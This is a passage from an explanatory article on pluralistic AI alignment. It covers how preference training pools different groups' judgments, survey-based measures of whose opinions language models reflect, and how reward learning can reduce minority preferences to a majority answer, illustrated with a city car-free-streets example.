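# Aligning AI with a whole population or with particular groups

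## What is the difference between aligning AI with people in general and with a particular group?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend or value, without harmful side effects. Much of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone aligning such a model has to decide whose preferences count. General alignment shapes the model to the combined preferences of a whole population, while targeted alignment shapes it to those of one specific group, such as a nation, a faith, a political camp or the members of an online forum.

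The choice between aligning AI with people in general and with a particular group matters when groups disagree. It hardly matters for many requests, such as a spelling check, because nearly everyone wants the same thing. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of a resident asking a chatbot whether the city should expand its car-free streets. The resident might live in the centre and walk to work, drive in from a suburb with no train, or use a wheelchair and care mainly about exemptions. No fact would settle a disagreement between these residents. The answer that the city as a whole would rate highest may suit one district badly, and an answer that pleases that district may annoy everyone else.

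### From a judgment to a trained model

A language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to continue text from the internet, but this training alone leaves it a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model at this stage completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with unrelated text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore train the model further, using human judgments.

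The basic data is the preference comparison, which records which of two responses a person judged better. For example, one response to the question about car-free streets might argue for more of them and the other for leaving the streets as they are. In its simplest form, the record contains the question, the two responses and the person's choice.

From many thousands of such records developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people would judge a response to be and expresses the prediction as a single number. The usual version rests on a formula for choices between two items, the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

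P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't account for who made each choice, so when two people disagree about the streets, their choices move the same pair of scores in opposite directions.

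In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert describes DPO as solving the same optimization problem with fewer components. In both methods, the comparisons determine what counts as a good answer.

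Current models go through preference training as one of several stages. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to reply to a question instead of continuing it, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. The choice of whose preferences to follow hardly matters when the task is arithmetic, but it does matter in the preference stage, where no answer key exists.

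### General preferences and targeted groups

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a large review of the field by Shen, Knearem and colleagues, distinguishes research that aligns AI with the "general preferences of humans" from efforts to align it with "specific targeted groups". The team narrowed 34,213 publications to 411, most of them from January 2019 to January 2024, and sorted the human values in them by whether they came from the individual, society, or the interaction between a person and a machine. Both kinds of research fall under society. According to the review, the research on specific groups examines its problem through lenses such as fairness, social norms and morality.

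Fairness concerns whether a model serves some groups worse than others, or harms them more. Social norms are rules of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of those who don't. Morality concerns right and wrong, and *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) distinguishes it from everyday norms by its stronger sense of obligation.

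Shen and colleagues draw the distinction briefly, and they conflate whose preferences a model should follow with which perspective a researcher uses to study them. Fairness, norms and morality are also relevant to general alignment, because a model that serves a whole country can treat some of its citizens unfairly, and moral rules are often meant to apply to everyone.

Shen and colleagues observed that many papers align a model with humans in general without specifying which humans. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, and also found that target populations were often poorly defined. When their annotators labelled the intended model behaviour in each paper, the most common label was "underspecified", though they worked from titles and abstracts and the full texts may have been clearer.

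Alignment data always comes from some set of people. A reference population is the defined set of people whose judgments decide whether alignment has succeeded. If a developer does not define one, whoever happened to supply the judgments fills that role. That group can be small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established the RLHF recipe for language models. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

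Other people influenced it too. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for the contractors, and the company's customers supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

The method worked very well by the contractors' own standard. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model with "a specific group of people", not with human values in general. They thought it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences, and suggested models that developers could adapt to the preferences of particular groups.

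"People in general" always means some population, which need not be all of humanity. In Wu and Bodhwani's scheme, it can be a representative sample of a single country. The distinction between the two kinds of alignment is therefore relative. Indonesians disagree among themselves, but a model that follows their opinion as a whole is aligned with people in general relative to Indonesia and with a particular group relative to the world.

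### How a model can match a population and miss its groups

A short formula links the two targets. Take a question x and a possible answer y. Write P(y | x) for the share of the population that gives this answer, P(y | x, g) for the share within group g, and w(g) for the group's share of the population. Then

P(y | x) = Σ w(g) · P(y | x, g), summed over all groups g

The population's distribution of answers is the weighted sum of the groups' distributions. The formula requires that the groups do not overlap and together include everyone. It fails for women and pensioners, for example, because some people are both and many are neither.

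If a model matches every group, and the groups are weighted correctly, it must also match the population. But a model can match the population without matching each group, as Wu and Bodhwani show with two groups of equal size. If we apply their numbers to the city, half the residents live in the centre, where a person chooses option A, more car-free streets, with probability 0.8. The other half live in the suburbs, where the probability is 0.2. The probability for the whole city is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If a model answers many times as a resident of each area and gets the two backwards, with 0.2 for the centre and 0.8 for the suburbs, its average is still 0.5.

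Total variation distance measures the error. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. The model's distance is 0 for the city as a whole, ½ × (|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6 for the centre, and also 0.6 for the suburbs.

A developer would have to be unlucky to end up with that model. Less perverse ones, worked out here from the same numbers, also come apart:

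| Model | Chance of A, centre | Chance of A, suburbs | Distance from city | Distance from centre | Distance from suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the two groups | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gives both groups the city average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gives both groups the centre's view | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Matches each group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer might get the second model by aligning it with the city as a whole and checking nothing else. The third succeeds as targeted alignment with the centre but fits everyone else badly. Only the last succeeds on every measure, and it needs to be told which group it is answering for.

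The perfect cancellation in the first row also depends on the groups being the same size. If 70% of residents lived in the centre, the city's true figure would be 0.62 and the reversed model would give 0.38, a distance of 0.24. A test on the whole population would then detect some of the error, but less than half of the error within each group.

Wu and Bodhwani present the reversal as a mathematical possibility and do not claim that anyone has met it in practice. There is evidence of uneven fit in real data, however. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) tested a small DPO-trained language model on two collections of human preference data, PRISM and Community Alignment. They grouped the people who made the judgments by education and measured how strongly the model favoured the responses each group had chosen. In both collections, some groups scored well above the average and others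 far below it. The groups with low scores had contributed fewer comparisons, so an average over all comparisons gave them little weight, and an average that counted every group equally corrected this only in part. The result concerns one model of about a billion parameters and one way of grouping people, but it shows that a model can have a respectable average score while fitting some groups much worse than others.

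### What a model can do with disagreement

A developer who has chosen which people to align a model with still has to decide what the model should do when those people disagree. Ordinary preference training aims for the response that people prefer on average. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that this treats human variation as noise, and they define three kinds of pluralism as alternatives.

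Overton pluralism means showing the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If asked about the streets, an Overton-pluralistic model would set out the case for a broad expansion, for an expansion with exemptions and for keeping things as they are. Deciding which views to include is difficult, because a careless choice gives a fringe claim the same standing as a serious one.

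Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully adopts a requested view. For example, a user might ask for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, and the model should base its answer on that priority. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broad label can reduce the people it describes to a stereotype. When a label names a group, Wu and Bodhwani therefore want evidence that the label not only changes the model's answer but also brings it closer to what members of that group have actually said.

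Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a population does. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should produce those answers in those proportions over many runs. This is useful for simulating a survey, but less obviously useful to a resident who asks one question and gets a single answer drawn from the distribution. The model would also express harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match, but leave the question open.

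The kind of pluralism and the choice of population are separate decisions. A recent survey, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), places work on particular cultures and groups under steerable pluralism, but the other two kinds can also be applied to a particular group. A model can reproduce the spread of answers inside one group, or set out the range of views that the group considers reasonable.

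Wu and Bodhwani therefore cross the two. They collected 70 works publicly available by 14 October 2026 and found 29 that both pursued an identifiable kind of pluralism and tied it to the judgments of a specified set of real people. Some papers belong in more than one cell, so the 29 papers produce 38 entries:

| | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
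| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Thirty-one of the 38 entries concern a country, a region or a subgroup, such as people of one age group or religion. This is weak evidence that the field prefers aligning AI with particular groups, because the entry rule excludes every paper that aligns a model with unspecified humans, and Shen and colleagues found many of those. More likely, researchers name a population only when they mean a particular one rather than everybody.

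Wu and Bodhwani caution that the zeros reflect the search and its rules, and do not prove that nobody has tried. The empty steerable cell is partly a matter of definition, since a request to adopt a viewpoint often names no population. The empty Overton cells are harder to dismiss. Researchers have ways to check whether a model predicts how suburban residents would answer a poll on car-free streets, and whether it can argue from their viewpoint. Nobody in this count had checked whether a model can describe how suburban residents disagree with one another.

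## Whose preferences do current models reflect?

Researchers usually test whose opinions a model reflects by giving it an opinion poll and comparing its answers with people's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* using OpinionQA, their collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, had asked Americans.

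### From a poll question to a score

Suppose a poll asks how far a city should expand its car-free streets and offers four options, lettered A to D, from "a great deal" to "not at all". The researcher gives the model the question and records the probability that its next word will be each letter, for example 0.08, 0.48, 0.16 and 0.08. The remaining 0.20 covers refusals and any other response. The researcher excludes it and divides each letter's probability by 0.80, which gives the model's answer distribution of 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%. The human distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, weighted to correct for people the survey reached too rarely or too often.

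The next step is to measure the distance between the two. Total variation distance works well for two options, but when the options have an order it counts a near miss and a complete reversal as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps it moves. For a question with N options, their score is

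alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

which they average over all questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. With invented figures for the streets:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Total variation | Wasserstein | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | | |
| Model 1 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

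Both models put 30 percentage points too few on "a great deal". Model 1 puts those points one step away, so its distance is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Model 2 puts them three steps away, so its distance is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

These scores seem to overstate how well the models match residents. Model 2 scores 0.70 even though its most common answer is "not at all" and the residents' is "a great deal", because a score of zero would require every resident to choose one end of the scale and the model to always choose the other. A score is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to another, such as the score for how well two groups of people match each other.

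A second common way to get a distribution from a model is to ask it to state the percentages. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes this method and examines how often the two methods differ on a group's most likely answer.

### What the first studies found

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models trained with human feedback tended to match less well. OpenAI's davinci, trained only on internet text, scored 0.772 with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711, a worse fit for both groups, with a larger drop for the conservatives.

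Part of the reason is that text-davinci-003 tended to give the same answer almost every time, which the next section explains. For example, it approved of President Joe Biden with a probability above 99%. None of the nine models represented people over 65, widowed people or Mormons well. Even the models that leaned liberal overall gave conservative answers about religion, so a single political label describes them poorly. Santurkar and colleagues intended OpinionQA as a tool for examining models and warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, since matching the US public exactly may be the wrong goal for many uses.

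Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one model, from Anthropic. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia chose it.

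To turn such gaps into a score, Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. If P is the model's distribution, Q a country's and M the average of the two, the distance is

√( ½ Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/M) )

and the similarity is 1 minus that. If we lump together every answer other than "a strong economy", the model's similarity works out at 0.55 for the United States, 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia. So the model is closer to Americans than to Russians on this question, but it isn't close to Americans. A ranking of countries hides this, because some country always comes first.

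Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Asking it how someone from Russia would answer did bring its answers closer to Russians' own, though it sometimes went too far. When answering as a Russian, it assigned a 73.9% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians hold.

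Few users ask a chatbot to answer poll questions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) instead had people talk with models and rate the responses. The 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, reported their backgrounds and values and talked with 21 models on topics they chose, often controversial ones. The dataset links 8,011 conversations to the participants' profiles.

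The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of this is chance, since the order of the leading models also varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people. A more reliable result, from the representative US sample, is that participants chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others picked at random, so no model in the study was the first choice of a majority. When Kirk and colleagues let 100 white participants choose a model for everyone, non-white participants were worse off than when a representative group of 100 chose.

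### Models vary less than people do

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied people and models using the same 60 everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. The polling firm YouGov recruited representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, a participant chose among four responses. Zhang and colleagues had prepared three of them, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced. The main analysis leaves out the fourth response, which was a Llama model's default reply.

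The analysis uses two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival", an emphasis on economic and physical security, to "self-expression", an emphasis on individual autonomy. For example, if a user writes about struggling with a loss, a traditional reply might mention the comfort of faith, while a secular one might mention that healing takes time. Each choice a person made counted as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the person's score was the average. The 21 models replied to the same requests in their own words, and GPT-4o judged where each reply fell on the dimensions. It judged the prepared responses correctly 80% to 91% of the time.

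In all five countries, people's scores spread widely around the middle, while nearly all the scores of models replying in English were both secular and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional than any of the models, more concerned with security, or both.

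The exact figure deserves some caution because a person's score rests on about 14 relevant requests and a model's on about 42, so chance alone would spread people's scores more widely. But chance doesn't explain why people's scores centre on the balanced response while the models' scores sit to one side. Americans also centred on the balanced response, so calling the models' lean "American" or "Western" is too simple. The models resemble some Americans, and OpinionQA had already found that models trained with human feedback best matched liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

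The uniformity also affects the preference comparisons for the next round of training, because the responses that people compare usually come from models. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four responses from one model contained no traditional response, or no survival response, so people who would have preferred one could not choose it. But when Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four responses representing diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60% on average, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. They used this technique to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

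Five is still a small number of countries, and more than 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States and Britain. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) covered more countries by starting from people who had already answered the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and used language models to turn their answers into realistic dilemmas. Each dilemma came with a response that fitted the respondent's answers and one that went against them, for about 500,000 items in all.

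Synthetic data of this kind could easily erase the differences between nations. To check, the team trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. Most of the signal survived in the synthetic data, where the classifier was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 89.4% on the original survey answers and 20% for random guessing.

The team then trained a small Llama model on one country's data at a time and scored its replies to 900 dilemmas against country profiles from GLOBE, a separate study of managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the error relative to these profiles by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, too little to be statistically significant. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' responses more typical of their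 country than the original's about two times in three, though the difference in Brazil could have been chance.

But the trained models stayed close to one another, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles. They hardly moved on gender equality, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training makes it harder to shift models towards less egalitarian answers. A model can move towards India's profile and still be much more like the model trained towards Japan's profile than India is like Japan.

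### The countries models choose

Another way to detect a default is to let the model choose which place to answer about. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight models 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages. In a typical question, the model had to choose a region or place and say what values shape family life there.

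The models mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Otherwise, they tended to choose the same few countries. Japan came first for five of the eight models and the United States for two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash named both equally often. In English, Japan came up 2,893 times across 10,560 questions. In some languages with little text on the web, such as Assamese and Sundanese, the models chose the language's home countries even more often.

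Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for the training stage at which the concentration begins. OLMo, a family of open models, has public versions from each stage, so they could compare the same model after training on raw text alone, after supervised fine-tuning (in which it learns to imitate example replies), and after the final stage. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries using normalised entropy, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 when every answer names the same country.

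| Model | Raw text only | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The drop comes with supervised fine-tuning, and later training does little to reverse it. The fine-tuned models named more countries than before, but gave the most common ones much more often. If this pattern holds generally, better preference comparisons would not prevent this concentration, because they are used after supervised fine-tuning, though they might still correct it. The evidence covers only English, and the comparison is imperfect because a raw-text model has to complete a sentence, while a finished one can answer a question.

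A model that uses Japan as an example also doesn't necessarily reflect the opinions of Japanese people. It could mention Kyoto in every answer and still give the secular, individualist advice that Zhang and colleagues observed.

### How much depends on the question's format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a model's answers to a poll often reflect the poll's design. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the direction in which the options ran and whether the model replied with a number or the option's text. These layout changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation across the average answers of the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model could therefore give answers close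 to one country's in one layout and close to a different country's in another.

Khan and colleagues also showed that leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to have a preference. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues made the model choose a side, it again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison.

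More recent work further supports the objection. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinionated text and measured whether their agreement with human answers rose or fell. In most cases, reversing the order of the answer options reversed the direction of the change. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that results also depend on whether the model reasons before answering and whether the researcher takes its most likely answer or samples many answers. Two common distance measures correlated only weakly with each other. Libovický recommends drawing dozens of samples and using several measures.

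Khan and colleagues' objection weakens some findings far more than others, and they do not conclude that such tests are worthless. It most weakens the exact ranking of countries in a study that used one layout. It affects OpinionQA less, because Santurkar and colleagues got the same overall results with other templates and shuffled options. PRISM and the Community Alignment study avoid the problem of lettered options because the models replied in their own words. Their weaknesses are PRISM's reliance on English-speaking crowdworkers and the Community Alignment study's reliance on an AI judge. The finding that models vary less than people has the most support, because it has appeared in poll answers, in free replies and in models trained on different countries' data.

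More realistic tasks sometimes give more stable results, but not always. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording the prompt changed models' scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3%, compared with 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. But when Khan and colleagues had models compare job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values, the models' preferences shifted, sometimes drastically, if they had to give their reasons first. Forced choices can also understate how well a model matches different cultures. *Break the Checkbox*, by Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, found a stronger match when models could answer freely.

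Researchers still disagree about whether naming a country brings a model's answers closer to those of its people. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises an earlier test in which GPT models gave Western European answers by default, and naming a country improved the match for more than 70% of countries. The PLURAL experiments found almost no gain. In steering tests, Khan and colleagues found that even with an optimised prompt, the average distance between models and people was 1.94 times the distance between the peoples of different countries. By that measure, another country's population was a better guide to Japanese opinion than a model told to answer as a Japanese person.

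Changing the language is an even less reliable fix. *Multilingual != Multicultural* compared three families of models with survey data in four languages and found no consistent link between a model's skill in a language and how closely its answers match those of the language's speakers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the point a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt, but no language has a fixed political lean, and the gap between two languages can narrow or reverse from one topic to the next.

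Most of these figures come from models that their makers have since replaced, so the gaps may have changed. Researchers have begun to test newer models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, for 13 combinations of language and country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with respondents to the European Social Survey, grouped by social background as well as nationality. Durmus and colleagues had averaged the answers within each country, which they acknowledged hides how much people there disagree.

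## What happens to minority preferences when everyone's are pooled?

Pooled training, the standard way to align a model with people in general, treats many people's judgments as if they all came from one person. A minority can lose out even when the data includes its fair share of members, because comparisons don't show how strongly anyone feels, and because later training can make the model give only the majority's answer.

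### From many people's choices to one set of scores

The developer usually fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, the chance that a person prefers A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. The formula has no term for the person choosing, so it assumes that everyone shares one reward and that people who choose differently do so by chance. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "preference homogeneity assumption". When it is false, the reward model fits an average rater who, as *PEBS* (2026) points out, corresponds to no actual person. People who supply more data also have more influence on the average, a problem that the Stanford course slides *Whose Preferences?* call volume-weighting.

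Suppose 70% of a city's residents live in the centre (group A) and 30% in the suburbs (group B). A chatbot can give three responses to a question about car-free streets. Response x recommends closing the whole centre to cars, z recommends closing it with exemptions, and y recommends changing nothing. When shown two responses, each person always picks the one they value more, and every pair comes up equally often.

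| Response | Value to A (70%) | Value to B (30%) | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: close the centre | 1 | −2 | 0.1 | 70% |
| z: close it with exemptions | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 50% |
| y: change nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 30% |

Group A ranks x first, then z, then y, and group B ranks them in reverse, so group A's preference wins each pairwise comparison 70 to 30. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.58 for x, 0 for z and −0.58 for y, so pooled training reproduces group A's ranking. By average value, however, z comes first and x comes last.

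### What a comparison leaves out

Comparisons record which response each person prefers, but not by how much. If group B valued x at 0.5 instead of −2, its members would still rank x last and every comparison would have the same result. But the average value of x would be 0.85, the highest of the three. The same data therefore fits both a city where x is the best response on average and one where it is the worst, and collecting more comparisons would not distinguish them.

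Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons of this kind. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

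Averaging can be criticized too, because it assumes that a point of value means the same to everyone and gives the most influence to the people who feel most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Real people choose less consistently than the residents in the example. Their choices range from almost random when they hardly care to nearly always the same when they care a great deal, so their consistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. If the residents chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on their own values, x would beat z only 42% of the time, because group B would almost always reject x and group A would favour it only slightly. Pooled training would then correctly rank z first, but would still rank x above y.

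Noise in people's choices helps, but Shirali and colleagues showed that the impossibility result also applies to people who choose with some randomness. Asking each person the same question several times doesn't fully solve the problem either. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that, for any fixed number of repetitions, two populations can give the same pattern of answers but have different correct rankings.

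### Pooled training works like an election

The share of comparisons that a response wins is its Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda promoted as a voting rule in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled reward learning ranks responses by their Borda counts, and Shirali and colleagues showed that DPO does the same.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the scores must rank responses by the share of comparisons they won. At the best fit, the model's average predicted chance that a response wins equals the share it actually won. In the city, the fitted scores give x a 64% chance against z and a 76% chance against y. Both figures are wrong, but their average, 70%, is right. A higher score always means a higher average chance against the same competitors, so the two rankings must match.

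The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score, and real training has neither. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result that RLHF matches the majority's preference on each pair of responses if a single person judges each comparison. In the city, both rules put x first.

How a Borda count ranks two responses depends on which other responses are included. Suppose the developer adds two mediocre responses that everyone likes less than z, but that group B still prefers to x. Response x still wins 70% of its comparisons, but z now wins 75% and moves into first place, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for breadth of acceptability over depth of support. They add that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training,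 which replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Response x wins all of its contests, so it would return to first place.

A broadly acceptable option can have a lower average value than the alternatives. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. The Borda count picks the medium summary, although the long and short ones both have a higher average value. In other cases, the same rule can pass over a good compromise.

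Shirali and colleagues also estimated how much this matters for 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of them, and the top answer for 136. The same thing could happen in training, even though chatbot responses differ from survey options, because the options compared often depend on what a model writes. If it writes ten paraphrases of one answer, that answer appears in many more comparisons.

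Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that in pooled training, as in elections, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the city were split 60 to 40 and everyone answered honestly, x would come first, winning 60% of its comparisons. But if group B pretended to like z best, z would win 70% of its comparisons and group B would avoid the response it hates.

### How a lead becomes the only answer

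If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, the first gets a slightly higher score. A language model trained simply to maximise its score will then give the first response every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe this effect in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

In practice, RLHF includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, training aims for

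chance of a response ∝ (its chance in the starting model) × e^(r/λ)

If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give each of the three responses about the streets, the fitted scores lead to these results:

| | x | z | y | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Strong penalty (λ = 1) | 53% | 30% | 17% | 0.30 |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.1) | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.10 |

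The more the model pursues the reward, the worse it serves the city on average.

The penalty introduces its own bias, toward the starting model. Suppose people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, and the reward model captures this perfectly. With λ = 1, if the starting model recommends apples 80% of the time, the trained model will recommend them about 90% of the time. If the starting model recommends apples only 1% of the time, the trained model will do so about 2% of the time, so the majority's preference almost vanishes. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards one side, "preference collapse".

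They found the conditions for collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they generated two responses to the same prompt, the starting model usually assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect length is part of the reason, because every extra word makes a response less probable. Their theory offers one possible explanation for why the OpenAI model in the OpinionQA study assigned a probability above 99% to approving of President Biden, though they did not test that model.

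Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied responses. In theory, the model then gives each response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, so a 70:30 preference stays 70:30. The simplest version made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, because it also rewarded variety among meaningless strings of words. A version that applied the bonus only to responses that were plausible under the starting model reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

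However, because the method matches the reward model, it also reproduces any errors in the reward model. In the city example, it would produce the middle row of the table, which has a much lower average value than always giving z.

### How much value pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how large the loss can be. They put every person's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and divide the best achievable average value by the average value that a method delivers. The method's distortion is the largest possible ratio across all populations. On that scale, the city's averages become 0.70 for x and 0.89 for z, so a model that always gives x has a ratio of 0.89 / 0.70 = 1.27.

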